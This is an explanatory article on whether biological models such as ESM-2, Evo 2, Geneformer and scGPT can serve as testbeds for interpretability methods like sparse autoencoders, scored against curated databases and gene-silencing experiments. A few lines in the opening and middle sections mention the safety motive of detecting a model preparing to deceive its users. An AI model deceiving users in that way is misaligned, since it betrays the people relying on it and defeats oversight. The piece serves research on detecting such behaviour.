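# Biological models as a testbed for interpretability methods

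## What interpretability methods can be tested against

A neural network gets its settings from training, and nobody specifies in advance what each part should do. Interpretability methods try to work this out afterwards by turning a network's internal activity, or its predictions, into a claim about what the network represents or computes. Researchers developed many of these methods for language models, the networks behind chatbots, largely out of concern for safety, since a method that could reliably show a model preparing to deceive its users would be very useful. These claims are hard to check because there is rarely an independent record to compare them with for a language model.

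Biological models are neural networks trained on protein sequences, DNA or measurements of gene activity in cells. They share much of their machinery with language models, and biologists have spent decades studying the proteins, genomes and cells that supply their training data. Some researchers argue that this makes them a better place to find out whether interpretability methods work. (The proposal is unrelated to "the biology of a language model", which is a metaphor for the study of a chatbot's internals and a different matter.)

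### Superposition

Each layer of a network holds a list of numbers, its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it fires for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Interpreting a layer by noting which inputs make each neuron fire therefore mostly fails on language models.

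The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this and explained how. Suppose a network represents each property as a direction in its *n*-dimensional activation space. At most *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The network can therefore store far more properties than it has neurons, but with some interference, since one active property looks like faint activity in others. Interference has little effect if most properties are absent from most inputs, because they are seldom active together.

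The simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition" has five properties of unequal importance and only two dimensions, one per neuron, to represent them. When all five are usually present, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active property also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. On the two far corners it registers as a negative number, which the network's next operation sets to zero. Neither neuron corresponds to any single property in this arrangement.

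*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general situation as one where far fewer properties are active at any moment than there are neurons, far fewer neurons than properties, and far fewer properties than patterns in which they can occur together. It is less certain how closely large networks resemble the toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models on invented data and thought it very unclear what would generalise.

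### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions that are in superposition, researchers train a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the network they are studying. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a language model reading the word "Canada". One would expect its activations at that point to be a sum of directions for things like "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", and the SAE is meant to recover those directions.

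It works in two steps. An encoder takes the activation vector **x** and computes a strength for every dictionary entry, and a decoder adds the entries back together in those strengths:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec})+\mathbf{b}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and *W* and **b** are learned parameters. **d**ᵢ is the *i*-th direction in the dictionary, *f*ᵢ is its strength on this input, and the sum **x̂** is the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has many more entries (*m*) than there are neurons. Each entry is called a "feature" and is proposed as a unit of what the model represents.

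Without a further rule the SAE could use thousands of entries at once and explain nothing. The classic rule is a penalty, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and λ sets how heavily the SAE pays for using entries. (The directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.) A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths on each input. No one tells the SAE what to look for. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which it fires.

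### Why the output is hard to judge

A trained SAE yields thousands of features, many with plausible names, but these may not be the units the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in the preprint of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that nobody knows the "true" features, and that finding them is the reason for using an SAE. The training objective is therefore only a proxy for the real goal, and the measures of success are also indirect. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, refers more mildly to an "imprecise understanding" of the true features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that researchers optimise proxies such as sparsity and accurate reconstruction because they lack ground truth labels for a language model's internal features.

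Reconstruction is a poor proxy for interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE with an unlimited dictionary that may use only one entry per input. It could store every activation vector as its own entry and reproduce them all perfectly, like a lookup table, while revealing nothing about how the model represents anything.

Less extreme cases need an artificial setting in which the experimenter chooses the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and then allowed the SAE to use only 5 at a time. The SAE learned directions that blended features which tended to occur together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so selecting by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong dictionary. With the limit set at 11, the SAE recovered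 the true features exactly, but in a real language model neither the true features nor the right limit is known.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder version with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type that reconstructed the activations reasonably well recovered only 3 of the 3,200. It is hard to say which of these conditions a real network resembles.

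Features that make sense to a human reader are limited evidence that an SAE has found what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Retraining an SAE can also produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case in which SAEs with about 131,000 features had just 30% of them in common, although they were trained on the same data from the same model and differed only in their random starting point. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's output as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov,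 Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat more reassuring results. It reports that the features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information that matters for prediction, and that the unstable ones reflect real structure which different runs divide up differently. Still, a feature may reappear because of a consistent bias in the method, not because the model uses it.

### Biological models and the records about them

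A large body of facts exists about the inputs to biological models, gathered for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Interpretability methods can be tested against these facts, though there is still no list of the models' true features.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once they are part of the chain. A protein language model treats each residue as a language model treats a word. Interpretability researchers have studied ESM-2 the most of these models. It learns by predicting hidden residues. Genome models work similarly on DNA. Evo 2 trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and can take in a stretch of a million at a time. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2's task is to predict the next DNA letter.

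Single-cell models take as input the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes, ranked by how active each is compared with its typical level, and learns to fill in genes missing from the list. Its developers trained the recent versions on about 104 million human cells (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*). scGPT receives each gene's name and activity level, and learns to predict levels hidden during training (*Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*).

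The main record for proteins is Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that human experts review. An entry summarises what is known about one protein, often down to the single residue. It may record where the protein binds a metal, which residues carry out its chemical reactions, and which segment forms a known structural unit. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, note that this information may be experimentally verified or computationally predicted, and that a curator evaluates both. An annotation, which is a label that curators or software attach to a gene, protein, residue or stretch of DNA, is therefore not always a measurement.

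The Gene Ontology labels genes by what their products do. Its terms cover molecular functions (such as binding DNA), places in the cell (such as the mitochondrion) and larger processes (such as copying DNA). Each annotation is a claim that a particular gene product has one of these characteristics. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms and about 1.14 million annotations with experimental support. The vocabulary is still changing, and over three years the curators added 768 terms and retired 4,173.

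Two further databases cover transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. *UniBind* (Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues, 2021) lists some 56 million binding sites in nine species, predicted from about 10,000 public datasets from ChIP-seq, a laboratory technique that locates a protein on the genome. *TRRUST* (Han, Shim and colleagues, 2015) lists 8,015 links between 748 human transcription factors and 1,975 other genes that they control, a small share of the links that must exist. Han, Shim and colleagues found these links by searching about 20 million abstracts by computer and checking the candidate sentences by hand.

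Gene-silencing screens differ from purely observational data because they record the effects of an intervention. In CRISPR interference, a molecular tool blocks one chosen gene in living cells, and sequencing the cells' RNA then shows which other genes became more or less active. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) did this gene by gene across the genome in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*. The results of such an experiment can contradict a claim that one gene controls another, even when the activity of the two genes usually rises and falls together.

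### External and internal ground truth

All of these records are about biology, whereas researchers use interpretability methods to make claims about a model. A crystallographer can show that four residues in a protein bind a zinc ion without knowing anything about ESM-2. Facts like this, about the protein itself, are external ground truth. Internal ground truth consists of facts about the model, such as whether ESM-2 uses a zinc-binding variable when it predicts hidden residues. Crystallography can't be used to test that claim. Researchers have to alter the relevant activity inside the network and see whether the predictions change as the claim implies.

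Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. An explanation can score well against Swiss-Prot without being faithful. For example, a feature may fire only on zinc-binding residues because it tracks a certain spacing of the amino acid cysteine, which happens to accompany zinc in the proteins tested. Or a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations) may find information about zinc binding that the network never uses to make predictions. A faithful explanation can also score badly. A model might have a variable that governs its predictions about zinc but marks the wrong residues, and a correct description of that variable would disagree with Swiss-Prot.

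Some studies test both whether a model's features match known biology and whether they affect its predictions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, matched the features of Geneformer and scGPT to the Gene Ontology, TRRUST and other databases. Because he regarded the matches as showing only a correlation between features and biology, he ran a separate experiment in which he switched off individual features and measured how the models' predictions changed.

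Researchers disagree about how well a method's agreement with known biology indicates that it can recover facts about a model's internals, and about whether a method that works on proteins or cells can be trusted on a language model. Optimists hold that curated labels finally make the quality of features measurable. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), which applied SAEs to ESM-2, compares protein annotations to the labelled positions of a board game. Some would put more weight on perturbation experiments, which can prove an interpretation wrong. Critics answer that agreement with biology shows what information a model contains but not what it computes. The labels are also incomplete, follow human categories, and cannot be used to confirm a concept that biologists lack. Elhage and colleagues raised that possibility early, suggesting that AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, might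 discover a chemical structure that humans would not at first understand. Other researchers prefer testbeds such as games, or networks with known features built in. Some doubt that success on any of these testbeds would carry over to the features that matter for safety, such as one tied to deception. Both sides can cite results so far. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), an overview of interpretability on scientific models, finds the work on proteins promising and the work on single-cell models more of a cautionary tale.

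## The case from curated labels

In the InterPLM preprint, Simon and Zou compare protein annotations to board-game positions because both let researchers judge a feature by something other than their own opinion. Anyone can check a chess model's feature against the position on the board. Annotations could serve a similar purpose for proteins, though judging a protein model's features takes more expertise than judging features that respond to text or images.

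Eric Ho argues more broadly in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that scientific models usually train on data from the physical world, which provides a ground truth to benchmark against. He adds that many of them have narrowly superhuman abilities, so their internal representations must be fairly sophisticated and should be a demanding test of interpretability methods. Ho's company sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe interpretability works. Kendiukhov, who trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, goes furthest and considers biological models arguably the best real testbed.

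Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure whether an interpretability method works, researchers need labels for a model's inputs that nobody derived from the model or the method.
2. Text has few such labels, so work on language models has to rely on proxies.
3. Proteins and genomes have many, which biologists assigned for their own purposes, often to single residues.
4. Biological models learn much of what the labels describe, although their training never shows them the labels.
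5. A good method should therefore produce features that match the labels, and a worse method should produce fewer or poorer matches.
6. Biological models are complex enough, and enough like language models, for a ranking of methods on one to be informative about the other.

The conclusion is that researchers should develop and compare their methods on biological models first.

Curated labels vary in how independent they are of prediction software. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) describe a circular case from medical genetics in *From conservation scores to language models*, in which curators classified some human gene variants partly by using prediction software, and researchers then tested such software against those classifications. The risk is milder with Swiss-Prot, but some of its annotations are predictions from sequence, so a match between a feature and an annotation may partly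 show that the feature and the annotation software respond to the same patterns.

Ho's two points are also in tension. A model that has learned biology that biologists don't know may well be a demanding subject, but there are no labels for checking the features that represent that biology. The same tension appears when researchers use one set of features both to test a method and to learn biology. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features from protein language models to help generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. That use requires a method that is already trustworthy, while testing the method requires biology that is already settled.

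### InterPLM

Simon and Zou worked on ESM-2-8M, the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They ran 5 million protein sequences through it, recorded the activations, and trained SAEs with dictionaries 32 times the size of a layer, or 10,240 features. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings. They used the standard measures to narrow down the settings, then chose the SAE whose features best matched the Swiss-Prot labels on a sample of proteins. Researchers studying language models usually have no comparable labels to guide this choice.

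For the main test, they took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and turned the annotations into yes-or-no labels for each residue. This gave 433 concepts common enough to score, including active sites, zinc fingers, disulfide bonds (which tie two parts of a chain together) and many named domains (the units from which larger proteins are built). They counted a feature as "on" at a residue if its strength exceeded a threshold. For each pair of feature and concept, they tried five thresholds and kept the one with the best F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's activity that falls on labelled residues, with recall, the share of labelled cases that the feature detects.

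That makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will score well by chance. So Simon and Zou picked the pairings on 25,000 of the proteins, tested them on the other 25,000, and counted a match only if it scored above 0.5 on both. This guards against chance matches, but it doesn't account for similarity between related proteins. Bulloni and colleagues describe a stricter practice, in which researchers group proteins by similarity and put each whole group on one side of the split. InterPLM halves a random sample, so close relatives can end up in both halves. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a feature would recognise the same kind of site in an unfamiliar protein family.

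In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and the features covered up to 143 concepts. Under the same scoring, at most 46 neurons per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. Bulloni and colleagues report a slightly lower count of 2,309 features for the later version in *Nature Methods*, and the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

These counts exaggerate the gap, because the dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. As a share, 14% of the neurons matched at least one concept, compared with 25% of the features. The 25% may be slightly high, since the preprint elsewhere reports that under 20% of features have a Swiss-Prot label. Its methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts may count twice. The number of concepts covered is more informative, because duplicate features can't raise it. Neurons covered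 15 of the 433 concepts and features covered 143, though a larger dictionary still gives each concept more chances of a match.

Single neurons are also a fairly weak baseline. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a public review site, valued the comparison but noted that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably label many of the unannotated proteins that the features pick out. This matters more for discovering biology than for a testbed, where the question is whether the method finds what the model has learned, even if that is easy to find by other means. The reviewers also asked why the study used only the smallest model, ESM-2-8M, which falls well short of the superhuman stress test that Ho had in mind.

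### Scoring a feature that marks two residues

The F1 score in InterPLM is not the usual one, and the difference can be enormous. Feature 7653 fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set contains 45 of these proteins. The feature fires on both positions in every one of them and makes no false calls, so its precision is 1.0. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which on these figures is about 180 residues long. Two residues out of 180 is a recall of 0.011, and so

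$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

When recall is counted per residue, a feature that fires in every tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else can still score very low. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per residue but counted recall per domain, treating a domain as detected if the feature fires anywhere inside it. The feature fires in all 45 domains, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

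This seems a reasonable reading of the label. When curators mark a domain, they mean that a stretch of the chain forms a unit, not that every residue in it does the same thing. A feature that marks two positions shared by the whole family has picked up something about the family. The change also doesn't reward random firing. A feature that fired at random on 1% of all residues would fire at least once in a 180-residue domain 84% of the time, but if the domain is rare, nearly all of the feature's activity would fall elsewhere and its precision would be close to zero.

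It does lower the bar, though. If a feature touches every domain at least once, recall is 1 and the formula reduces to

$$F_1 = \frac{2P}{P+1}$$

where *P* is precision. This exceeds 0.5 as soon as *P* exceeds one third, so a feature can match a concept even though almost two thirds of its activity lies outside it.

InterPLM has a similar example. Three features carry the label "TBDR beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in a family of proteins that bacteria use to take up nutrients. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first feature is specific to these proteins, but the other two respond to beta barrels more broadly, as Simon and Zou point out. If recall is close to 1, a score of 0.611 corresponds to a precision of about 0.44, which means that more than half of the feature's activity falls outside the proteins in its label. The label is too narrow to describe this feature,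 even though the feature helps predict which proteins have the label.

The change may also favour SAE features over neurons, even though both were scored the same way. Sparse features tend to be narrow and lose points on recall, which the new rule relaxes, while neurons that respond to many unrelated things lose points on precision, where the requirement is unchanged. Some of the gap between 46 and 2,548 could therefore come from the scoring, and publishing the counts under both rules would show how much. The correction looks fair for comparing one SAE with another, but it lowers the standard if people take the result as the number of features with a correct biological name.

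### Shuffling the weights

The matches might also have come from the SAE and the data, with the model contributing very little. To check this, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which kept the architecture and the set of values but destroyed what the model had learned in training. They ran the same proteins through the shuffled model and repeated the SAE training, selection and scoring, though with 6 settings per layer instead of 20. No feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid.

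The amino-acid features are not surprising. Each residue enters the network as one of about 20 types, and even a scrambled network will tend to respond to each type with a distinct pattern of activity that an SAE can detect.

Similar controls have given much worse results for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or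 pieces of words) and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more complex in later layers. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so it can score well on this test.

The scrambled protein model produced features of the same kind, and they would have passed a test of whether they could be described, since "fires on cysteine" is a good description. They failed when compared with Swiss-Prot labels because those labels depend on context. Whether a particular cysteine forms a disulfide bond depends on the rest of the protein, so a network that only passes along the identity of each residue can't predict it correctly. This is probably the best evidence for the proponents' case. Heap and colleagues ask for measures of how abstract a feature is, and curated labels provide a rough one.

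Another result in InterPLM suggests that the labels measure something different from automated descriptions, so neither can replace the other. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features and predict how strongly each would activate on new proteins. The predictions were fairly good, with a median correlation of 0.72, but they were hardly any better for features that matched Swiss-Prot well (the correlation between prediction accuracy and Swiss-Prot match was 0.11). Simon and Zou take this as a sign that descriptions work even for features without annotations.

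The control shows that the biological matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. The scrambled network had none, so the SAE, the amino acid content of the proteins and the number of comparisons can't have produced the matches on their own. It would be good to repeat the control on larger models, because Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models than in the larger ones.

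The control does not test the SAE. Testing it would mean leaving ESM-2 intact and randomising the dictionary. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models are a control of this kind, and they did well on more than the automated interpretability score. When the researchers used the five most useful features to identify a property from the activations, the SAEs with frozen parts were only 3–8% behind fully trained ones. Those whose dictionary directions could move slightly preserved the language model's predictions about as well as some fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. If a partly random dictionary also matched about 140 Swiss-Prot concepts, InterPLM's counts would be good evidence about ESM-2 but very little about SAEs.

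Comparing a trained network with a shuffled one also can't show whether the trained network represents a biological concept or a simpler sequence pattern that usually accompanies it, because the shuffled network probably represents neither.

### Genome models

A test is of little use if every method passes it. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, give reason to think that interpretability methods can do badly when tested against labels on DNA. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods in genomics, and found that 86% used a single method, nearly half judged the output by eye, and most reported only one to three successes. They then systematically tested five methods, none of them an SAE, that score each position in a DNA sequence by its importance to a model's prediction. The models predicted whether a given transcription factor binds to the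 sequence. For each method, they took the stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much it overlapped with the binding site recorded in UniBind.

On one of the three models tested, all five methods did reasonably well for the factor CTCF, with median overlaps above 0.5. The medians were mostly 0.2 to 0.4 for GATA1 and for MAX, which had also been chosen as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all overlaps were close to zero. Any of the five methods would have looked good in a paper that showed only a few CTCF sequences.

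The methods also disagreed with one another. The rank correlation between any two, averaged over models and factors, was below 0.4. Without labels, a researcher could tell from such disagreement that some of the methods must be wrong, but not which ones, and couldn't detect a case where all of them miss the site.

However, a low score may be due to the model rather than the method. SP1 binds in DNA rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T. A model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters and ignore the binding site, and a method that accurately showed this would score close to zero. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test of faithfulness for this reason.

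*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies InterPLM's approach to Evo 2, using a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations on 42 of 55 concept evaluations, and 26 scored above an F1 of 0.7. The SAE brought no improvement on the other 13, a less lopsided result than InterPLM's. In a comparison of SAEs trained on different data, training on DNA from several species, and on longer stretches of it, improved the recovery of human genomic features. Results like this may be the most practical argument for curated labels, because the labels give people training SAEs a way to choose data that does not depend on reconstruction error or on anyone's impression of the features.

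### What a match licenses

The feature with a score of 0.998 for TBDR beta-barrels is a nearly perfect match. On proteins like those in the test set, it therefore activates almost only inside these barrels and finds nearly all of them. Given the shuffled-weight control, it is also reasonable to conclude that ESM-2 learned something in training that distinguishes these barrels. No single neuron matched this concept, so the SAE also made the information easier to access.

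The results support a fairly narrow ranking of methods. SAEs isolate annotated concepts better than single neurons do in ESM-2-8M under InterPLM's scoring, and they usually do better than raw activations in Evo 2. Ranking SAEs against probes or partly random dictionaries would require new comparisons on the same labels.

Some of the 7,692 unmatched features may be as real as the 2,548 matched ones, because Swiss-Prot may have no label for what they detect. In a few cases, an apparent false alarm pointed to an annotation that was missing from the database. Only an intervention on the model could test whether ESM-2 uses the barrel feature to predict a hidden residue, and the feature's score of 0.998 does not show that it does.

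## The case from experiments that can refute an interpretation

An experiment is a harder test of an interpretation than a database match, because the interpretation can predict a measurement that nobody has made yet, and the result may contradict it. A database match compares a feature with existing knowledge, and researchers can consult the labels while still choosing a layer, a threshold or an SAE, as Simon and Zou did with Swiss-Prot.

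Suppose a feature in Geneformer is active on a certain set of genes, and a researcher concludes that it represents the genes that one transcription factor controls. Silencing that factor should then change the expression of those genes more than that of others. If it doesn't, the result is evidence against the interpretation, however well the interpretation agrees with TRRUST.

Experiments matter most for claims about causes, such as the claim that a transcription factor controls certain genes. The genes a factor controls tend to rise and fall with it, but so do many genes it doesn't control, such as those active at the same stage of a cell's life. Training a model only to fill in missing genes does little to teach it the difference, but researchers can tell the two groups apart by silencing the factor.

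Even a well-controlled match to a database does not test a feature's causal role. *RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to fold proteins, adds a control that InterPLM lacked. An SAE feature receives a Swiss-Prot label only if it outperforms an untrained dictionary of the same size. In one of the models, 13.7% of the features passed this test, compared with 1.1% of the untrained entries. But the paper calls its labels "descriptions and not causal tests", because the researchers did not remove or add any features.

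### A ladder of tests

Researchers can test a feature's label in several ways, most of which don't require a laboratory. For each kind of test, the table gives a result that would count against the interpretation above, that a feature represents the genes one factor controls.

| Test | What researchers do | A result that would count against the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a database | Compare the feature's top genes with the factor's listed targets | Few of the top genes are on the list |
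| Controlled edit to the input | Move the factor up or down in the cell's gene list and rerun the model | The feature's activity stays the same |
| Intervention inside the model | Switch the feature off and rerun the model | Predictions for the factor's targets change no more than predictions for other genes |
| Existing perturbation data | Look at cells in which an earlier experiment silenced the factor | The genes that changed are not the ones the feature marks |
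| New laboratory work | Write down which genes should change, then silence the factor in cells that nobody has tested | Those genes behave like any others |

Edits and interventions need only a computer and directly test what the model computes, while laboratory data test whether the interpretation is right about biology. Existing perturbation data are cheap to use, but they cover only the experiments others chose to run, and a researcher can look at the results before settling on an interpretation. New laboratory work costs the most and leaves the least room to adjust a claim after seeing the results.

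### Features in Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov compared the features of two single-cell models with databases and switched some of the features off. He also checked Geneformer's features against gene-silencing data. Geneformer's features did well in the database comparison, fairly well in the switching-off test, and badly against the gene-silencing data.

He trained a TopK SAE on each layer of both models, with 4,608 features per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 untreated K562 cells, a widely used human leukaemia cell line, in Replogle and colleagues' dataset. For scGPT he used 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

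For each feature he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they shared an entry in a database more often than chance would explain. The databases were the Gene Ontology, TRRUST, two collections of biological pathways and a record of which proteins interact. He counted a feature as annotated if it had at least one significant entry. By this standard, 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 active features had an annotation, as did 31% of scGPT's 24,527. The share in individual layers ranged from 29% to 59%. Many of the matches look like textbook biology. One feature in Geneformer's first layer was most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

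The standard is fairly lenient because genes that work together are usually active together, so an SAE that had learned only which genes are active together would still match many pathways. Of 336,067 significant matches across Geneformer's layers, only 2,222 concerned gene control, meaning that they were with a transcription factor's targets in TRRUST, though this is partly because TRRUST is a small database.

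Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer uses its features by setting 50 well-annotated features from layer 11 to zero, one at a time. For each feature, he divided the change in the model's output for genes that fit the annotation by the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The highest ratio, 114.5, was for a feature annotated as restraining cell differentiation.

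Some of this specificity follows from the design. Kendiukhov annotated each feature based on the genes on which it was most active, and setting a feature to zero directly alters only the positions where it was active, so some extra effect on those genes is almost guaranteed.

The very high ratios also come from dividing by numbers close to zero. The feature with the ratio of 114.5 changed the output by an average of −0.208 for its own genes and +0.002 for the rest. The second average may be near zero partly because rises and falls cancelled out. A feature for the mitotic spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides, had a far larger effect on its own genes (−2.799) but a ratio of only 7.6, because it also shifted the others by −0.367. The experiment is decent evidence that Geneformer's output depends on these features, but weaker evidence that it depends on them in the way their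 labels suggest.

The same test found no specificity in scGPT. The median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features reached 2. But Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' original activity levels, so he ran scGPT with every gene set to 1.0. Activity levels are half of what scGPT takes as input, and no real cell has all its genes equally active. He thinks the true specificity is probably higher. Until someone repeats the test with real values, the result is very weak evidence about scGPT either way.

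The perturbation test used cells in which Replogle and colleagues had silenced one gene per cell. Kendiukhov chose 100 silenced genes, 48 of them transcription factors with targets in TRRUST, and ran 20 cells for each gene through Geneformer. He counted a feature as responding if its activity differed significantly, and by more than a set amount, from its activity in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, he then checked whether the top genes of the responding features included more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

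Of the 100 knockdowns (experiments that silence a gene), 92 changed at least one feature, and the average was about 2.5 features. This is a modest result because silencing a gene changes the cell that Geneformer takes as input, so some features should differ. Only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced responses that matched their known targets, below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

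This test gave a less favorable picture than the databases did. In layer 11, where he ran it, the features had 112 significant database matches with the targets of transcription factors. From those matches alone, it would have been natural to conclude that the layer represents which factor controls which genes.

The 6.2% figure is less reliable than it looks, however. Kendiukhov checked whether the responding features' top genes were targets listed in TRRUST, not whether those genes had changed in the silenced cells. The two can differ because a factor may control a gene in one tissue but not in leukaemia cells. TRRUST is also incomplete, so a feature could respond to a factor's real targets and still fail the check. Scoring the same features against the genes that measurably changed in each knockdown would be a better test, and the data for it already exist.

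Kendiukhov checked one other explanation. K562 cells are all of one type, so data from them might lack the variety an SAE needs to learn separate features for different factors. He trained new SAEs on an equal mix of K562 data and data from immune, kidney and lung cells. In layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors (10.4%) now passed. In the three other layers he tried, between 0 and 4 passed.

None of the original three were among the five that passed this time. This looks a lot like noise. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, between two and three of the 48 would pass per run on average, and random sets of three and five would share no factor about 71% of the time.

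Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer itself, not the SAE or its training data. The control supports only the part about training data, because changing the cells that the SAE learned from made little difference. The type of SAE, the dictionary size, the rule of taking 20 top genes and the TRRUST lists all stayed the same. Any of these could still explain the low score, and he names several of them as limitations. His conclusion may well be right, but a second line of evidence supports it better than this control does.

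### Attention as a map of gene control

That evidence comes from a companion study of a more popular method. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each of their layers computes attention weights, which set how much one gene's representation draws on each of the others. Researchers often interpret these weights as showing which genes control which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested that interpretation against the silencing data. The experiment determined the correct answers, which were the genes whose activity had changed after each knockdown.

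He scored the map by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a gene that changed above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 280 knockdowns in K562 cells, attention from one of Geneformer's later layers scored 0.704. Correlation between the activity of two genes, which requires no neural network, scored 0.703.

Simple facts about individual genes were much better predictors. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881, even though this ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters silenced. Some genes change easily and others hardly ever do, so a method can score well above 0.5 by identifying the genes that change easily, without any information about what controls them. A predictor that Kendiukhov built from several such facts scored 0.895, and adding attention changed that score by −0.0004.

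As with the SAE features, attention had looked better when compared with databases. Early-layer attention agreed with records of protein interactions, and late-layer attention agreed with records of gene regulation. But when he adjusted for how active each gene is overall, attention lost about three quarters of its above-chance agreement with TRRUST.

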